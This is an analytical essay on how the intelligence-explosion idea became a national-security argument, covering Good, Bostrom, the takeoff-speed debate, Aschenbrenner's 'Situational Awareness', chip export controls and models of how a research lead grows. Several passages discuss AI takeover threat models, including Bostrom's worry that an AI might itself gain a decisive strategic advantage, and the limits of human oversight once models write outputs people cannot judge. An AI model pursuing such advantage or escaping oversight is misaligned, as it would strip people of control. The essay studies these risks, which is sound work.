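# The intelligence explosion as a national-security argument since 2024

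## What is an intelligence explosion, and how was it tied to state power before 2024?

An intelligence explosion is a period of rapidly accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that begins when AI systems can do most AI research themselves. People who expect one think it will take AI from roughly artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people, and superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work.

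For decades the idea of an intelligence explosion mainly occupied people who worried about whether humans could control a superintelligent machine. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recast it as a matter of national security in a set of essays that includes *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the resulting position the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its holders reason that once AI does the research, whoever is ahead will pull further ahead, can then use its AI to develop weapons, and will eventually be able to disarm everyone else with little loss to itself. They also assume that the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it. Most of this argument predates 2024, and its first step is about sixty years old.

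### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who broke German naval ciphers with Alan Turing during the Second World War and later worked for British signals intelligence. He set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided, Good added, that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

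Good wanted the machine built soon. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on it, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the mechanism to an earlier paper by Good, from 1959, and quotes Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage.

Good's predicted date was wrong, and his argument has a gap that later writers have spent a lot of effort on. Even if a machine can design a better one, each round of improvement could take a long time. If every improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress could be slow for decades or stop altogether. In Good's version, humanity as a whole loses, and rival countries play no part in the reasoning.

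### Bostrom and the single winner

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed both the speed of an intelligence explosion and who would win. He proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the "optimisation power" applied to it, meaning the amount of skilled design effort, divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. Early on, nearly all the effort comes from human engineers. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined.

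Growth from there depends on recalcitrance. If it stays constant and the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence, growth is exponential. Bostrom's faster case starts from a steady human effort, *c*, that doubles the system's capability, *I*, every 18 months. A steady effort can only produce steady doubling if recalcitrance falls as capability rises, so he sets it at 1/*I*, which gives a growth rate of *cI*. If the system then adds its own effort, equal to *I*, the growth rate becomes (*c* + *I*)*I*. Counting from the crossover, where *I* equals *c*, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, compared with about fifteen years at the old pace. The formula reaches infinity at 18 months, so it must stop holding before then, as Bostrom acknowledges, citing the physical limits of computing.

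He offered the calculation as an illustration, and it should be treated only as one, because the result comes almost entirely from the assumption about recalcitrance. He conceded that nobody knew the shape of the recalcitrance curve, but he had reasons to think recalcitrance might be low around human level. One missing insight might be holding back a system that is otherwise ready. There may also be plenty of spare computing power, the chips on which AI models train and run, so a project with working software could buy more machines and run more copies.

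Bostrom then asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Applied to a state, the term has to mean a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger. A fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely because it can be shorter than the leading project's head start. Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the superpowers had raced. The runner-up was about one month behind in human spaceflight, 49 months behind on the atomic bomb, and 60 months behind on missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. If takeoff lasts days, even a one-month lead lets the first project finish before the second begins, but if it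 lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time.

Suppose an intermediate takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months before the next, the leader finishes in month twelve, while the follower doesn't reach its crossover until month fifteen. The lead is still six months, but when the leader finishes, it separates a superintelligence from a system that still depends mainly on its engineers. Bostrom compared this to two cyclists on a hill, where the distance between them grows once the first passes the top and starts downhill.

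(Bostrom's own labels differ a little from later usage. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. Most later debate uses only two words, with "fast" for weeks or months and "slow" for years or decades.)

All of this assumes that the follower can't copy the leader. Bostrom recognised that imitation works against the leader, though he thought a follower too far behind might be unable to use what it learned, and that a strong enough leader could stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. Copying is a more serious problem with present-day systems because a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. A single successful theft could therefore close a gap that took years to open.

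In his book, Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff. He thought a powerful state might also steal a foreign project or, failing that, destroy it, though he observed that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for such projects. To consider what a state might do with a decisive advantage, he looked at the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike to preserve this monopoly. The United States instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted, and an arms race followed.

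The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years without gaining control of the world, which is an awkward precedent for the view that a lead is decisive. Bostrom suggested that the United States may have been able to take control but chose not to. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant doubted this, arguing that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it.

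Bostrom's main worry, however, was that an AI might gain the advantage itself. He argued that human governments have reasons not to take over the world, such as aversion to risk, moral limits and confusion about what would happen next, and that an AI might have none of them. A government worried about this problem of control would have had no obvious reason to hurry.

### The turn to slow takeoff

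Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted early on that a single winner would emerge. In Grace's reading group, he agreed that very fast change would give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took the rest of the world by surprise. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became ten thousand times more productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. At a thousand times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He added that a firm that grew that rich was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start taking other people's.

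His essay "Takeoff speeds", from February 2018, turned these doubts into a general position, which he summarised in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018). He defined slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth, since doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, and the world economy has been growing at around 3 per cent.

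The argument has two premises. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will build the worse version first. The second is that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact as the real thing. Together they imply that AI will already have transformed the world by the time anyone builds the most powerful systems. Christiano thought the historical record supported this pattern very well. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, which is an important one for a national-security argument. The best objection he knew of was that chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but have nothing like a slightly worse civilisation. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers will be trying to make every intermediate system useful.

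If last year's system is nearly as good as this year's, the leader has only a modest edge at any moment, and several developers sit at similar levels. Governments also get years of visible disruption in which to react. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) summarised the view he kept hearing, which was that growth would be continuous and spread over many projects, trade and theft would distribute the gains, and coalitions would form against any frontrunner. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) made the same point about states, arguing that if AI improves military power gradually, rivals can build their own systems and keep rough parity, so coming first is worth much less.

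Most of the evidence, though anecdotal, suggests that this became the working assumption for much of the field. Readers of Christiano's shorter post credited it with shifting many people's opinions. A forum question, *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019), complained that no established researcher had replied in full after fourteen months. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

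Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff, went through the essay line by line in an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that the precursors have proportionate effects. The Wright brothers' prototypes, for example, did not fly 80 per cent as well as the Flyer. Similarly, he argued, an AI with 95 per cent of the crucial technology might do almost nothing of note, or regulators might keep it out of the economy, until a slightly better one did everything. His logic seems right. Smooth technical progress doesn't guarantee that its consequences will be smooth too, so Christiano's second premise is an empirical bet. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that AI will make a sudden jump, either.

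Kokotajlo's objection matters more for what came later, because he granted the slow takeoff and argued that one project might win anyway. Christiano expected something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that at several points during the real Industrial Revolution, the strongest power could have beaten the whole world of thirty years before; the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If history ran 10 times faster, those thirty years would shrink to three, and at 100 times faster, to under four months. The leader would not have to out-invent everyone else combined, since it could use all the public discoveries and keep its own secret. He put the chance of some project gaining the ability to take over at 30 per cent or more.

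Kokotajlo labelled this an argument by analogy. Its weak point is the assumption that a leader can keep its technology secret, since Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed. He answered that an AI project leaks less than a whole economy, and that the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. How much a lead of months could grow depends on how far AI speeds up research, which nobody had measured in 2019.

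Meanwhile, the expected length of a "slow" takeoff was shrinking. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Progress in this model is gradual and continuous throughout, but it would fit within a single presidential term.

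### Security policy before June 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, parts for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. This was the most important American security measure on AI in these years, but the officials behind it were concerned with things other than an intelligence explosion. Lawyers at Covington, in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described a new approach of technology containment, which National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had previewed in remarks three weeks earlier.

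The controls reached well beyond finished chips. The bureau explained in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that Americans would need a licence to support the production of certain chips in China. By default, it would refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips).

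Officials explained their reasons at length in the text of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for jobs such as radar and jamming, to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to watch its own citizens. They also noted China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. In their explanation, they treated AI as a tool for existing armies and police forces and didn't mention AGI or an intelligence explosion.

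The bureau did discuss nuclear weapons. It quoted an American intelligence assessment that China was building a larger and more survivable missile force to secure its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked first. The bureau feared that better chips would help China strengthen that force. The passage does not include the later argument that a superintelligence might one day take away that capability.

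Public documents can't show what officials discussed in private, and a statement of legal reasons reveals only part of what they thought. Still, as late as December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea of racing to superintelligence had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. As they saw it, the prevailing aim was a general technological lead over China, which a government can pursue without believing that the race has an end. But the 2022 controls covered computing power, which an intelligence explosion would require in large amounts, so an administration that came to believe in one would already have a tool for acting on that belief.

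## How did "Situational Awareness" turn the intelligence explosion into a security argument?

On 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that gave governments a reason to act on the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that AI would soon take over AI research, that the resulting superintelligence would decide the balance of power between the United States and China, and that the American government would end up running the effort to build it. He admired the export controls of 2022, but he thought American companies were leaving their research, which he considered more valuable than chips, almost unguarded.

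Aschenbrenner had spent the previous year working with OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak of sensitive information. He then founded an investment fund based on the essays' expectations.

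### Six steps from a trend to a government project

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The computing power that effectively goes into the best AI models grows about tenfold a year. By the end of 2027 it will be roughly 100,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.
2. Growth on that scale, along with better training and tools, makes AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027.
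3. AI companies then run the equivalent of about 100 million researchers, who make a decade's progress in a year or less.
4. This turns AGI into superintelligence by the end of the decade.
5. Superintelligence squeezes a century of military progress into less than ten years, so a lead of a couple of years, or perhaps only months, is enough to defeat any rival.
6. The American government won't leave such a weapon to a private company, and by 2027 or 2028 it will have some form of AGI project of its own.

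Much of this was familiar from Good and Bostrom. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that people in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and it credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream. He added dates and quantities. He also wrote about a state winning, whereas Good and Bostrom had written mainly about a machine winning, and he thinks the survival of democracy depends on which state it is.

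### How the numbers work

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner counts "orders of magnitude", meaning tenfold increases. Developers had been raising the computing power they used for training by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Algorithms had been improving at about the same rate, getting the same result from less computing. Multiplied together, these gains raise "effective compute" tenfold a year. Four years at that rate would give a 10,000-fold increase, but his best guess is 100,000-fold. The extra tenfold has to come from either a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he calls plausible, or unusually fast progress in algorithms.

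Aschenbrenner translates computing power into ability by comparing models with children. He likens GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Effective compute grew by a factor of 30,000 to a million between the two, so he argues that another increase of that size should produce something like an expert. He also expects large gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing whatever stops a model from using abilities it already has. In 2024 a model could usefully spend a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) on a problem, which he equates to a few minutes of human thought. If it could use millions, it could do several months' work. He thinks a little reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, might be enough to teach models to do this.

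Aschenbrenner's test for AGI is whether a system can fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. The test leaves out robots, laboratories and most of the economy because AI research happens on computers, and only that job has to be automated for an intelligence explosion to begin.

The figure of 100 million researchers comes from a footnote in *From AGI to Superintelligence*. Aschenbrenner supposes that companies will have tens of millions of chips, measured in units of Nvidia's A100, each costing about a dollar an hour. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so the chips could produce around a trillion tokens an hour. He assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing a trillion by 6,000 gives somewhat under 200 million human equivalents, and he reserves half the chips for experiments. The calculation shows that there could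 be enough chips for that many researchers, but not that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of a good researcher's thinking, which he has to establish in the second step.

He considers the limited supply of chips for experiments, which all the researchers would have to share, the most important bottleneck, so he doesn't claim that a million times more researchers would make a million times more progress. He claims they would get at least ten times more out of the chips by testing ideas at small scale, choosing experiments better and checking code carefully enough that it works first time. Colleagues at AI companies told him that just avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

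The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who argued that tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to the leading models because they don't have the chips. Aschenbrenner replied that most of them had been working on the wrong problems and lacked the companies' private knowledge, and that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more computing for experiments than OpenAI without pulling far ahead of it. These are fair replies, but the factor of ten is still an informed guess, which he defends largely by saying that he finds a smaller number hard to believe.

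A second obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner agrees, and asks whether progress would add research capacity faster than it makes further progress harder. He estimates that over four years, algorithms became about 100 times more efficient while the research staff of a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If AI does the research, a hundredfold gain in efficiency allows a hundred times more research, and the next hundredfold gain requires only ten times more, so each gain would more than supply the research needed for the next. But this attributes all of the past progress to people. By his own figures, the computing power used in training also grew about a hundredfold every four years, and if the computing power available for experiments kept pace, it may account for much of the progress. Automated researchers would have to rely largely on the chips already in place. Aschenbrenner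 argues that even if progress doesn't sustain itself, going from hundreds of researchers to 100 million would give it an enormous one-time boost.

He also sketches a slower schedule in case the last tenth of a researcher's job is hard to automate. In this version, AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 a year later, and 10 or more in 2028 or 2029. Superintelligence still arrives by about the end of the decade.

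### From a lead in AI to a military victory

*The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with roughly equal numbers beat it in a ground war that lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 or 30 years in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and tank sights. These were all comprehensible technologies, and he thinks a superintelligence wouldn't need to invent anything godlike to create a similar advantage.

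If a century of progress takes a decade, each calendar year is worth ten ordinary ones, and a lead of two or three years matches the one the coalition had. That is the basis for his claim that "a year or two or three" could be decisive. The same arithmetic doesn't show that a lead of months would be decisive, because six months would be worth only about five years of ordinary progress, and armies five years apart in technology fight on fairly even terms.

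Aschenbrenner's claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" depends on the mechanism Bostrom described, in which a fast takeoff turns a short head start into a large gap in ability. The leader might then use its first superintelligences at once. He suggests hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders with instant death, and engineered diseases. Here he writes "perhaps" and "plausible", and he makes the claim conditional on the explosion being fast. Elsewhere in the series he tends to omit this condition. *The Project* calls a lead of months "potentially decisive in military conflict" without it, and much of his case against treaties also assumes that such a lead could be decisive.

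The Gulf War is also a favourable comparison for Aschenbrenner's argument. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them for years, whereas a superintelligence would begin with designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce drones by the billion, but he allows that robotics could delay this by a few years. A rival two years behind might then have its own superintelligence before the leader could field the new weapons in quantity, although it would still be behind in making them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the 1991 war can't support his belief that a superintelligence could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they were used. That claim depends on submarines, sensors and missile defence.

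### Secrecy as a safety measure

*Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in the series, argues that a lead in AI is useless if the other side can steal it. The essay distinguishes two things a spy might want. The first is the weights of a finished model. Aschenbrenner thought that the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little, but that a country that stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could immediately start its own intelligence explosion, however far behind it had been.

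The other is what he calls algorithmic secrets, the methods behind the models. He thought companies were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI, and he predicted that they would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. He thought American companies' private methods were worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He estimated that the chip controls raised Chinese developers' costs only about threefold.

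His evidence was mostly about how easy theft would be. Thousands of people had access to important secrets, with almost no vetting. A man charged with stealing AI code from Google had allegedly pasted it into a notes application and saved it as PDF files. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI lab, rated itself at level zero on a scale where level four is needed to resist the most capable states.

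He thought China could use what it stole. It could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Some people objected that stolen methods are worth little without the practical know-how to apply them. He answered that Chinese developers already had this know-how, since they were training large models themselves, and that someone could pass on the missing recipe in a one-hour call.

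Aschenbrenner takes his historical example from the atomic bomb. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A German physicist then got the same measurement wrong, and with no published result to check it against, the German project turned to heavy water, a much worse route. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed the project. The German effort had other troubles, including a lack of money and official interest, but the case shows how withholding a single result can delay a rival by years.

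Later work supports part of his diagnosis. RAND, a research organisation that often advises the American government, says better algorithms increase effective compute about threefold each year and warns that leaks could save adversaries years of work. It considers these insights harder to protect than model weights because they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, though it doesn't consider the problem hopeless. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Even if that is right, it doesn't mean that China has obtained a breakthrough worth ten times as many chips.

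Aschenbrenner expected the main secrets to leak by the middle of 2026 and the government to take charge in 2027 or 2028, so most of the lead would be gone before the government could protect it. He knew this, so he wanted companies to act immediately. He pointed to trading firms that keep secrets a competitor could learn in an hour, and he thought private companies could hold off ordinary industrial espionage until the state stepped in. When people objected that tight security would slow American research, he replied that it is better to keep an advantage growing at 90 per cent of full speed than to lose it all to theft.

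### What a lead is supposed to buy

In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner explains that developers make models behave by having people rate their answers and rewarding the good ones. This fails when people can't judge the answers. If a model writes a million lines of code in a language it has invented, no human rater can tell whether the code has a security hole. A fast intelligence explosion would take developers from systems they can supervise to systems they can't in under a year, while the consequences of a mistake would grow from an embarrassing reply to a possible catastrophe.

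He was nevertheless an optimist. "I am not a doomer", he wrote, and he expected developers to muddle through by aligning the first slightly superhuman systems, then setting millions of them to work on aligning their successors. That takes time and computing power, so the size of a country's lead matters. A country two years ahead can stop for six months during the explosion to make sure its systems are safe and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country only two months ahead can't stop.

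Aschenbrenner argues that the danger is a close race, so anything that widens the American lead also makes the world safer, including locking down laboratories and rushing to build power stations, whereas people who worry about losing control of a superintelligence ordinarily want everyone to slow down. In *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism" and contrasts it with the views of those who want to pause AI and those who deny that it carries serious risks.

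The reasoning holds only if the leader actually uses its lead for safety, and Aschenbrenner gives reasons to doubt that it would. He reports that no AI company had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety, and he isn't sure a government would be competent either. The leader would also have to know how far ahead it was, while receiving, in the scenario he imagines, intelligence reports that China has just stolen the weights. And if each month of lead brings victory closer, it would be very hard to justify to a general giving up six months for safety.

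The obvious alternative is a treaty, which Aschenbrenner calls "fanciful". By the time both governments understood AI well enough to fear it, he argues, both would also understand what winning was worth. Arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated could gain little by secretly building more. If a few months of progress on AI are decisive, a country that cheated could win outright. This is a good argument as long as a lead of a few months really is decisive. If superintelligence takes many years to turn into military power, a country would gain much less by cheating, and there would be more time to catch it.

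Aschenbrenner does want a deal with China, but only after it becomes clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on its own AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in its affairs. But by his own account, the United States would by then be able to break that promise without consequences. It is hard to see why China would rely on the promise, or why it would wait quietly for the offer.

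### "The Project"

Aschenbrenner predicts that officials will reach these conclusions on their own. He compares the moment to early 2020, when the United States went from ignoring the coronavirus to shutting down and spending trillions of dollars within weeks. He also compares it to the atomic bomb effort, which began with a committee in 1939 and became a full programme only in December 1941. He expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the government's AGI project, which he calls The Project, to be under way by 2028 at the latest.

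He thought the companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, or "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture, without necessarily being nationalised. Congress would provide trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join, and other countries could share the benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves.

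He wants this partly because he thinks only a state can keep out another state's intelligence service. He also thinks someone in command of a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he would rather trust constitutional checks such as courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders than the head of a start-up. He says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry, but that working at an AI company changed his mind about this one.

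Aschenbrenner says his main claim, that the government will step in whether anyone likes it or not, is "not normative, but descriptive". If an arrangement like Boeing's counts as stepping in, much ordinary defence contracting might qualify too, and the prediction would be hard to get wrong. His predictions of a merger, trillions in spending and a secure site are much better tests. But he also calls The Project the only sane option, which is a recommendation. One early reply, *Against Aschenbrenner*, argues that describing the world this way helps to make it so.

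### The argument over 2027

In August 2024, the legal and security website Lawfare published a long critique by Trent Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*. He mainly disputed Aschenbrenner's AI timeline, arguing that it relied on four leaps of faith, and mostly did not challenge the military claims.

Kannegieter questioned the comparison of GPT-4 with a high-school student, pointing out that students can do many jobs GPT-4 couldn't and rarely invent court cases for a legal brief. He also questioned whether language models can reason. He cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84, and tests in which GPT-4 got at most one answer in ten right once multiplication reached five digits. He doubted that there would be enough good training data, or that researchers would stop models from making things up, a problem he found mentioned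 only once in the 165 pages of "Situational Awareness".

Aschenbrenner had addressed the shortage of data in the essays. He wrote that models skim a textbook once, whereas a student rereads it, argues about it and tries the exercises, so there should be ways to learn more from the same text. He added that insiders were confident. Kannegieter called this faith that someone would find a solution, which was roughly accurate at the time. Aschenbrenner himself acknowledged "a very real chance things stall out".

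Events since then have favoured Aschenbrenner on reasoning. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering, much as the essays had anticipated. Models of this kind later did well on the kinds of puzzles and calculations that Kannegieter had used as evidence. Kannegieter's point about reliability has held up better, since an automated researcher that builds on its own errors is of little use, however clever. At the start of December 2026, the forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 has about a year left.

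Kannegieter also argued that leaders can justify almost anything if they believe a contest for survival will end within three years. He cited the red scares and the domino theory that helped lead the United States into Vietnam. Even a ten-year delay would leave time to do safety research, build trust between governments and perhaps develop different kinds of AI. He noted that AI researchers in a large survey didn't expect even odds of automating their own work until around 2060, though he conceded that the respondents might not be typical.

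Aschenbrenner's case for hurrying is that this decade is unusual. Companies can go from spending millions on a model to spending hundreds of billions only once, and he expects progress to slow sharply after the early 2030s. So if AGI doesn't come soon, it may be a long way off. This is a sensible reason to think the late 2020s are more likely than any later decade. It also ties his policies closely to his dates. A superintelligence in 2045 might be just as powerful a weapon, but it wouldn't be a reason to move researchers to a secure site in 2027.

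### The author's money

Kannegieter noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions for a fund based on the same thesis, and argued that such incentives called for closer scrutiny. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), gave a ten-point summary followed by a "reality check" that began with Aschenbrenner's roots in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. He had earlier helped run a charity for Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency firm FTX collapsed in 2022.

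The fund, also called Situational Awareness, opened in July 2024 and did very well for two years. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that its assets peaked at $45 billion in July 2026. The fund had borrowed heavily, so when shares in chip companies then fell, its lenders demanded more collateral. It had to sell its leveraged shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount, which left it with around $10 billion. Within a week or so, Aschenbrenner had made a new $400 million bet, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (Hedgeweek) reports that by November he was considering a relaunch that would again use borrowed money.

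The fund gave him a financial interest in persuading people that AI would keep growing, and readers are right to take that into account. He didn't hide it, and he mentions in the essays having bet heavily on Nvidia in early 2023. But an investor who risks this much on an idea probably believes it. The fund gained because he saw early how much companies would spend on AI, and it collapsed because he had borrowed too much. Neither result is evidence about whether a country with a two-year lead could disarm its rivals.

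## How far could a small lead grow once AI speeds up AI research?

Aschenbrenner's military case assumes that AI speeds up AI research about tenfold, so that a decade of progress takes a year. When he wrote, nobody had a good measurement of the speed-up. In autumn 2026, outside evaluators measured it at a single company and estimated that it was about twofold, with wide uncertainty. A tenfold speed-up would turn a lead of a few months into one of several years, while a twofold speed-up would leave it fairly close to its original size.

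### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two developers progress at the same pace and the leader is *L* months ahead. Once AI does much of the leader's research, the leader moves *s* times faster. The follower reaches the same point *L* months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken *s* × *L* months at the original pace, and this is the new gap between them. If *L* is 6 and *s* is 10, the gap is 60 months, or five years. If *L* is 6 and *s* is only 1.5, the gap is nine months.

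Then the follower speeds up too. If both now run at the same constant *s*, the gap stops growing. The leader stays ahead by five years of ordinary progress, but the follower is still six months behind in calendar time, as it was at the start.

For the gap to keep widening, *s* has to keep rising. Say it is 2 at the threshold and doubles after each year's worth of progress. The leader gets through the first year's worth in six months, the second in three months and the third in six weeks. A follower six months behind trails by one year's worth of progress when it reaches the threshold, and by two and a quarter when the leader finishes its third. (Like Bostrom's formula, this one reaches infinity, here after twelve months, so something has to stop it sooner.)

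Real thresholds are less sharp than this, because AI helps with research well before it can do most of the work. A company that sells access to its best model also speeds up any rival that can buy access. Both effects make the gap smaller than *s* × *L*.

### Theft and copying

If the follower steals the leader's model weights, *L* becomes the age of the stolen copy. If *s* is 10, a month-old copy cuts the gap from 60 months of progress to 10. The follower now has the leader's automated researchers as they were a month ago. It can stay a month behind if it has as many chips as the leader to run them on, but with fewer it will fall further behind again.

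Stolen methods help less, because the follower still has to train a model with them. If a method is two months old when it leaks and training takes three months, *L* is five, only slightly better than six. The same is true of published methods. A follower can also train its model on the answers of a rival's public model, but this only helps it catch up with what the rival has released. A leader can limit this copying by keeping its strongest model in-house, but it then gives up the sales that model could have made.

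In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. If they are right, the 2019 argument for a single winner made by one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, is much weaker, because it depended on the leader keeping its technology secret.

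### When does progress keep accelerating?

In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. They called this number *r*.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so research speeds up in proportion to improvements in the software. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling also makes research 2.8 times as fast, so the next takes about 30 per cent less time. If *r* is 0.7, research becomes 1.6 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 23 per cent longer. Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1.

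*r* is hard to estimate because it depends on what counts as research effort. If only staff count, Aschenbrenner's hundredfold gain in efficiency from a tenfold increase in researchers makes *r* equal to 2, which implies explosive growth. But if experiments matter as much as people do, and the computing power for them grew a hundredfold, then total effort grew about 32-fold and each doubling of it produced only 1.33 doublings of software efficiency. Once AI takes over the research, the number of researchers multiplies but the number of chips doesn't, so only half of the research input grows as software improves. That lowers *r* to about 0.67, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

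An intelligence explosion could still happen, because better software may give a company smarter researchers as well as more of them. In this example, progress would accelerate if each doubling of efficiency multiplied useful research labour by more than about 2.8.

Thomas Kwa, of the evaluation organisation METR, and his readers considered a stricter version of the bottleneck objection, in which half of a developer's work is something other than coding and nothing can substitute for it. Even free and instant code could then at most double total output. Kwa's colleagues disagree with some of his modelling, but the example shows why a company can automate nearly all of its programming and still speed up much less than expected.

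### What METR found at Anthropic

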